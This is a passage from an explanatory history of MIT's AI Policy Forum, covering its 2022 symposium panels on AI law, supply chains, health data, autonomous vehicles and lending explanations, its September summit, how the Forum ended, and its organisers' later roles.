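The task forces may still have written their reports. They could have sent them privately to officials, which would fit Asu Ozdaglar's description of the Forum working "behind the scenes", or the chairs could have published the findings under titles that do not mention the Forum. Private advice can change policy, but the launch plan was for tools that governments around the world could use, and a health ministry with no contacts at MIT could not use a report sent privately to other officials.

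## The 2022 symposium and summit, and how the Forum ended

The Forum held its second symposium online on 19 May 2022, with four 80-minute panels. Two, on clinical data and autonomous vehicles, continued subjects from the 2021 task forces. The other two, on AI laws and auditing, covered several sectors, so they could address problems that three groups working in separate fields might each miss. Finance had no panel until the summit in September.

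### Design choices for an AI law

In an interview with MIT News a week before the symposium, Luis Videgaray said that lawmakers had become very active on AI after a long silence, and that the new laws followed different schools of thought. He named three choices that anyone drafting such a law has to make.

One question is whether the law should bind companies or only advise them. The US National AI Initiative Act, in force since January 2021, coordinates federal research and imposes no duties on companies, while the EU was drafting binding rules with penalties. Governments can revise voluntary guidelines quickly, but companies can ignore them without penalty.

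Another question is whether to write a single law for all sectors or a separate law for each. The Forum had set up its task forces in the expectation that separate laws would work better. Separate laws can be much more exact, for example about how many tumours a diagnostic tool may miss.

The last choice is whether to regulate what goes into an AI system, mainly its training data, or what comes out. Videgaray compared regulating outputs to the disparate impact doctrine in American consumer finance, under which a lending policy could be unlawful if it harmed one group much more than others without a good business reason, even if nobody intended that.

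Suppose a bank deletes race from its training data but keeps postcodes. In a segregated city, the model can infer much of the deleted information from postcodes, and it might approve 70% of white applicants and 45% of black applicants. The bank has obeyed a rule about inputs, but a rule about outputs would require it to justify the gap. The two kinds of rule can also conflict, because a bank that isn't allowed to record race will struggle to measure the gap.

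Videgaray did not say which options he preferred. The symposium's first panel discussed the same choices, and MIT News' *Exploring emerging topics in artificial intelligence policy* quotes all three panellists. Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, said the growth of the internet had shown the limits of self-regulation, because companies struggled to balance their own interests with the public's. He thought regulation tends to have only two phases, "too early to tell" and "too late to do anything about it". If so, governments may have to act while it still seems too early.

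That is a good argument for starting early, but early rules may not cover later technology. The EU's draft AI Act classified AI mainly by use, and by 2023 negotiators disagreed over how to treat language models that have many uses. The Act became law in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Bans on some uses have applied since February 2025, and duties for makers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Duties for high-risk uses were due in August 2026, but the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them.

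The other two panellists talked about trust. Bitange Ndemo, a former senior official in Kenya's information ministry, said he would trust an AI system that was as consistent as an honest person. But consistency isn't enough, because a model can consistently underrate women. Eva Kaili, a vice-president of the European Parliament, wanted people to trust AI the way they trust medicines, which they know somebody has checked. This is a better standard but harder to apply to AI, because a company can change its model every month, whereas a pill stays the same after approval.

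MIT (2022) had also advertised Ro Khanna, a member of the US House of Representatives, for this panel, but the final agenda does not list him. The discussion of AI laws therefore included a European legislator but no American one.

### Responsibility in the AI supply chain

Aleksander Mądry's main concern in the May interview was how companies obtain their models. He said they increasingly outsource both the creation of training data and the training itself, which puts a chain of businesses between the data and the final customer. He asked how policy should deal with responsibility split among these businesses and with risks that arise at the "seams" between them.

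For example, one firm sells records of old loans from a period of low unemployment. Another trains a model on them and accurately reports how well it performs on similar loans. A third packages the model as a lending service, which a credit union buys during a recession. The model misjudges many applicants because its data came from different economic conditions, even though each firm's product works as described. Nobody in the chain was responsible for checking for that mismatch.

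Mądry also warned of "mono-cultures", where so many companies rely on the same model that they all make the same mistakes. If five lenders each wrongly refuse one in ten reliable borrowers, and their errors are independent, all five will refuse only one reliable borrower in 100,000. If they all use the same model in the same way, all five will refuse one in ten, even though each lender's error rate is unchanged.

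Foundation models, the large models on which many companies build their services, make both problems worse. Lenders that buy from different suppliers may still depend on the same underlying model. Mądry's examples of foundation models were Google's BERT, OpenAI's GPT-3, Meta's OPT-175B and two Chinese models, Huawei's PanGu and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's Wu Dao.

The brief for the symposium's auditing panel included this problem. The Forum said there was a growing consensus that audits should be central to AI regulation, but no clear way to carry them out at scale. It also said that outsourcing and "core" models complicated the task. An auditor at the credit union can test the model's decisions but may have no right to see the training data, which belongs to a firm two steps away.

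The panelists were well suited to the question. Diane Lye ran technology for the card business at Capital One, a large bank. Elham Tabassi worked at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and Renaud Vedel coordinated AI policy for the French government. But MIT's written account of the day mentions auditing only in passing and reports no proposals from the panel.

### Health Wide Reach

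The symposium's most detailed policy advice was on health data. Marzyeh Ghassemi and David Sontag of MIT and Ziad Obermeyer of the University of California, Berkeley, had organised a series of sessions called AIPF Health Wide Reach, in which specialists in AI, policy and health looked for ways to give researchers more access to good clinical data while respecting patients' privacy. Each participant presented on a topic and had to propose a concrete policy. The topics included law and funding, technical methods to protect privacy, and schemes for limited access to data.

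MIT News reported four of the group's recommendations:

- update regulations to promote data sharing, with easier access to legal safe harbours
- expand funding for private health institutions to prepare datasets for research
- reduce the obstacles to research on health data that the federal government creates
- look carefully at the ethical principles that govern data sharing

A safe harbour is a set of steps that protects an organisation from liability if it follows them. HIPAA, the American health privacy law, has one for removing identifying details. A hospital that removes 18 listed kinds of identifier, such as names and exact dates, from patient records can share those records without asking each patient. Hospitals like this because they know when they have done enough.

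But a safe harbour protects the hospital more reliably than the patient. MIT researchers had warned at the 2019 AI Policy Congress that patient data is nearly impossible to anonymise fully, so a wider safe harbour could leave patients with more of the risk. One answer is to limit access, as UK Biobank does by letting only approved researchers use its volunteers' data, under agreed conditions. Its legal counsel, Jonathan Sellors, was on the panel. Asu Ozdaglar had said in May that the problem needed both regulation and new technology.

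The case for opening up federal data is stronger. Ghassemi argued that if public money pays for data that ought to be accessible, the steps for getting it should be easy to establish, so that more kinds of researchers can take part. Those steps could be made clearer without weakening privacy conditions. On the broader conflict, Ghassemi said only that "you can't satisfy all levers or buttons at once" and that the trade-off deserved careful thought. The Forum had started from that position in 2020, and the published recommendations contain no rule for deciding how much privacy to give up.

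The panel leaned towards sharing health data. It included the chief executive of Dandelion Health and a senior employee of Datavant, both health-data companies, but nobody from a patients' organisation.

MIT announced in June 2022 that a report with the recommendations would come out soon, but it does not seem to have appeared. Web searches find no copy, the Forum's health care page describes only the 2021 task force, and MIT AI Policy Forum's *News* does not mention the report in that summer's items. The group may have published its findings in a journal without using the Forum's name.

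### Autonomous vehicles

The last panel asked how self-driving cars could serve people with poor access to transport, fit in with buses and trains, and win public trust. It also asked how regulation should balance safety against the performance of the whole road system, including congestion and emissions.

For example, if cars in a lane pass a given point two seconds apart, the lane carries 1,800 cars an hour. If a regulator requires three seconds, to give the software more time to brake, the lane carries 1,200. Fewer cars may crash, but the other 600 must queue, take another road or stay at home. A company that tests one car at a time would barely notice the loss of capacity, because it appears only when many cars follow the rule.

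Prashanthi Raman of Cruise and Mark Rosekind of Zoox, both self-driving car companies, joined the roboticist Emilio Frazzoli and the data scientist Dawn Woodard on the panel. It included no serving regulator. Ozdaglar had asked in the May interview what would happen to lorry drivers, delivery workers and people who rely on public transport, but the panel had no representative of those groups either.

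### The September summit

MIT presented the long-delayed summit of 28 September 2022 as a free virtual event, according to insideHPC's *MIT AI Policy Forum Virtual Summit Sept. 28 to Explore Challenges* (2022). It attracted more senior officials than the earlier events, including Gary Gensler, chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, and Erie Meyer, chief technologist at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Tabassi of NIST returned, and Mathias Cormann, the OECD's secretary-general, opened the day. Two other announced speakers, UNESCO's head, Audrey Azoulay, and the US standards official Laurie Locascio, do not appear in the programme that OODA Loop published the next day.

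Stephen Schwarzman, the College's main donor, also spoke, sharing a slot on AI in education and business with MIT's president, Rafael Reif. Gensler, whose agency oversees investment firms such as Schwarzman's Blackstone, spoke in the same session.

One panel discussed AI rules across national borders, including possible treaties. Julie Bishop had raised this problem in 2021, and Angela Kane of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation, returned to the nuclear comparison. The other two panels dealt with consumer finance and social media.

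#### Explaining a refused loan

In a second interview with MIT News, shortly before the summit, Videgaray said that consumer lenders in the United States and many other countries must explain decisions that harm a customer, such as refusing a loan. He said banks find this harder as they rely more on machine learning, because they cannot easily explain how a complicated model reached its answer.

Even a bank that can inspect its model may have no single right explanation for refusing a loan. Suppose a typical applicant scores 700 and the bank refuses anyone below 650. Maria has a low income and a short credit history, and scores 600. She would have scored 690 with only the low income and 680 with only the short history. Either score would have been enough for a loan, so the bank refused her because of the combination.

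The bank has to divide the missing 100 points between the two factors. If it starts with a typical applicant and changes the income first, income accounts for 10 points and credit history for 90. If it changes the history first, history accounts for 20 and income for 80. Averaging the two orders gives 45 for income and 55 for history. Averaging is a sensible convention, but a bank that could choose its own method could also choose which reason Maria hears.

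Videgaray suggested that the industry might need new standards as well as new tools. The example supports him, because better software can calculate all three answers, but a regulator has to decide which one counts as an explanation. He added that financial technology firms were selling lending tools to both large banks and small credit unions, so the lender that has to give the explanation may not have built the model.

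#### Gensler on relying on one provider

Gensler extended the worry about shared suppliers from borrowers to the whole financial system. In remarks that MIT News reproduced from Politico, he said that if many financial technology firms build on one AI provider, the provider becomes "every bit as systemically relevant as maybe a stock exchange". In *SEC's Gary Gensler on how artificial intelligence is changing finance*, Vereckey reported that Gensler also warned in the same conversation that a future financial crisis, perhaps in 2027 or 2034, could stem from predictive data analytics.

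He nonetheless saw no need for rules specific to AI. He argued that governments generally do not write new laws for new tools, and that existing laws on investor protection and financial stability already state what the public wants. Existing law works well for some problems. A broker must put a client's interest first, and breaches that duty if its app steers clients towards options trades because those trades earn the broker more money, whether a person or a model makes the suggestion. Gensler asked academics to work out how to build an algorithm that is neutral in this sense.

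It works less well for his main example. Gensler noted that public policy normally applies to activities, such as selling a security, or to entities, such as a bank or an exchange. A company that supplies a model to 300 lenders may be neither a bank nor an exchange. Regulators can require each lender to check its supplier, but each might reasonably find that its own exposure is small, and none can see that the other 299 would fail at the same time. Someone has to look at the combined exposure, which probably requires a new power to collect information from AI providers or their customers.

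#### Social media

Social media had no task force in 2021, but in May 2022 Ozdaglar named it as one of the three sectors that most needed attention, with health care and mobility. In September Ozdaglar explained why reform was difficult: some people think platforms remove too little misinformation and extremism, while others think they silence too many views. A rule that satisfies one side gives the other more to complain about. American law also limits reform, including through the First Amendment and Section 230, which shields platforms from most liability for what users post.

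Ozdaglar pointed to tools that could avoid part of this dispute, including antitrust cases and a tax on online advertising. The tax would make holding people's attention less profitable without requiring an official to judge any post. But it might also push platforms to charge their users. The economist Daron Acemoglu, the legal scholar Martha Minow and Alejandro Poiré discussed reform on the summit's final panel.

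#### Loss of control

Both 2022 agendas were about the effects of AI systems that companies were already using or selling. Loss of control over advanced AI, in which people can no longer correct or stop a system that acts against their wishes, was not one of the Forum's announced topics, and none of the published panel descriptions mentions it. The panel on treaties might have touched on it, and so might the conversations with Cormann and with Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, which have no published descriptions.

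### How the Forum ended

The Forum held no known public event after the summit. An MIT Schwarzman College of Computing web page describes the Forum as "a global effort" that held three events "during its tenure", but gives no date or reason for its closing. The page lists the Forum's subjects as mobility, finance and health care, omitting social media, and wrongly credits the Forum with developing principles.

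In late 2026 the Forum's home page, *A global collaboration moving from AI principles to AI practice*, still described yearly cycles in the present tense, below a database error. Mądry's biography for Congress listed him as a co-lead in March 2023, so the programme may have formally existed for at least five months after the summit. MIT may have stopped organising events without deciding to close the Forum.

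### MIT's later policy work

MIT returned to AI policy in 2023 with a set of briefs from a sixteen-person committee. The Forum had listed five of the sixteen among its steering committee and leadership group: Dan Huttenlocher and Ozdaglar, who helped lead the work on the briefs, and Videgaray, Simon Johnson and Sendhil Mullainathan. However, MIT EECS's *MIT group releases white papers on governance of AI* does not mention the Forum and calls the committee ad hoc. The shared membership makes it likely that the Forum had some influence on the briefs, but MIT did not present them as a continuation of the Forum's work.

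The main brief took positions on questions the Forum had left open. It proposed that existing US regulators should handle AI in their own fields where possible, and that providers should state each tool's purpose in advance to make clear which rules apply. For example, a system that diagnoses patients would come under medical law.

The brief also addressed Mądry's question about supply chains. The company that provides the final service would usually carry the main liability, but the maker of a component could share it if the component did not perform as promised. This would help when a supplier exaggerates a model's accuracy, but it would not settle the credit union's case above, in which every supplier kept its promise. Users would be responsible for obvious misuse, which the brief compared to putting a fork in a toaster.

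For problems that existing agencies could not handle, the committee wanted public standards for AI audits and suggested considering a self-regulatory organisation modelled on FINRA, which supervises American stockbrokers under government oversight. Unlike the Forum, the committee wrote mainly for US policymakers and published its advice in full.

MIT held a similarly named event, the AI and Society Forum, on 12 May 2026. Its main organisers were the School of Humanities, Arts, and Social Sciences and the College's ethics programme, Social and Ethical Responsibilities of Computing. Huttenlocher gave opening remarks and Mullainathan joined a panel, but MIT News' *Exploring the societal impacts of AI* does not connect the event to the AI Policy Forum.

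The subjects, jobs and democracy, were also different, and MIT researchers presented their own work. Chara Podimata, for instance, described a study of 12 major AI models during the 2024 US election season. The models' answers about the election varied greatly with the background and political leaning a user stated. Podimata's team was preparing another audit for the 2026 midterms.

### The leaders' later posts

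Mądry went to OpenAI, which made one of the foundation models he had discussed in 2022. In 2023 he set up its Preparedness team, which tested models for "catastrophic risks" before release, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reassigns AI safety leader Madry, The Information reports*. This work was much closer to the problem of losing control of AI than anything on the Forum's agendas.

OpenAI moved Mądry to another research post in 2024. Reuters' *OpenAI assigns new project to AI safety leader Madry in revamp* reported that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the new project very important. Fortune (2025) described the role as related to AI reasoning. He has since left OpenAI to start a venture on the economic effects of AI, according to AIChief's *Aleksander Madry Exits OpenAI*, a summary of a report in The Verge.

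Videgaray was still a senior lecturer at MIT Sloan when he served on the 2023 committee. Huttenlocher, who had announced the Forum in 2020, was still dean of the College in 2026.
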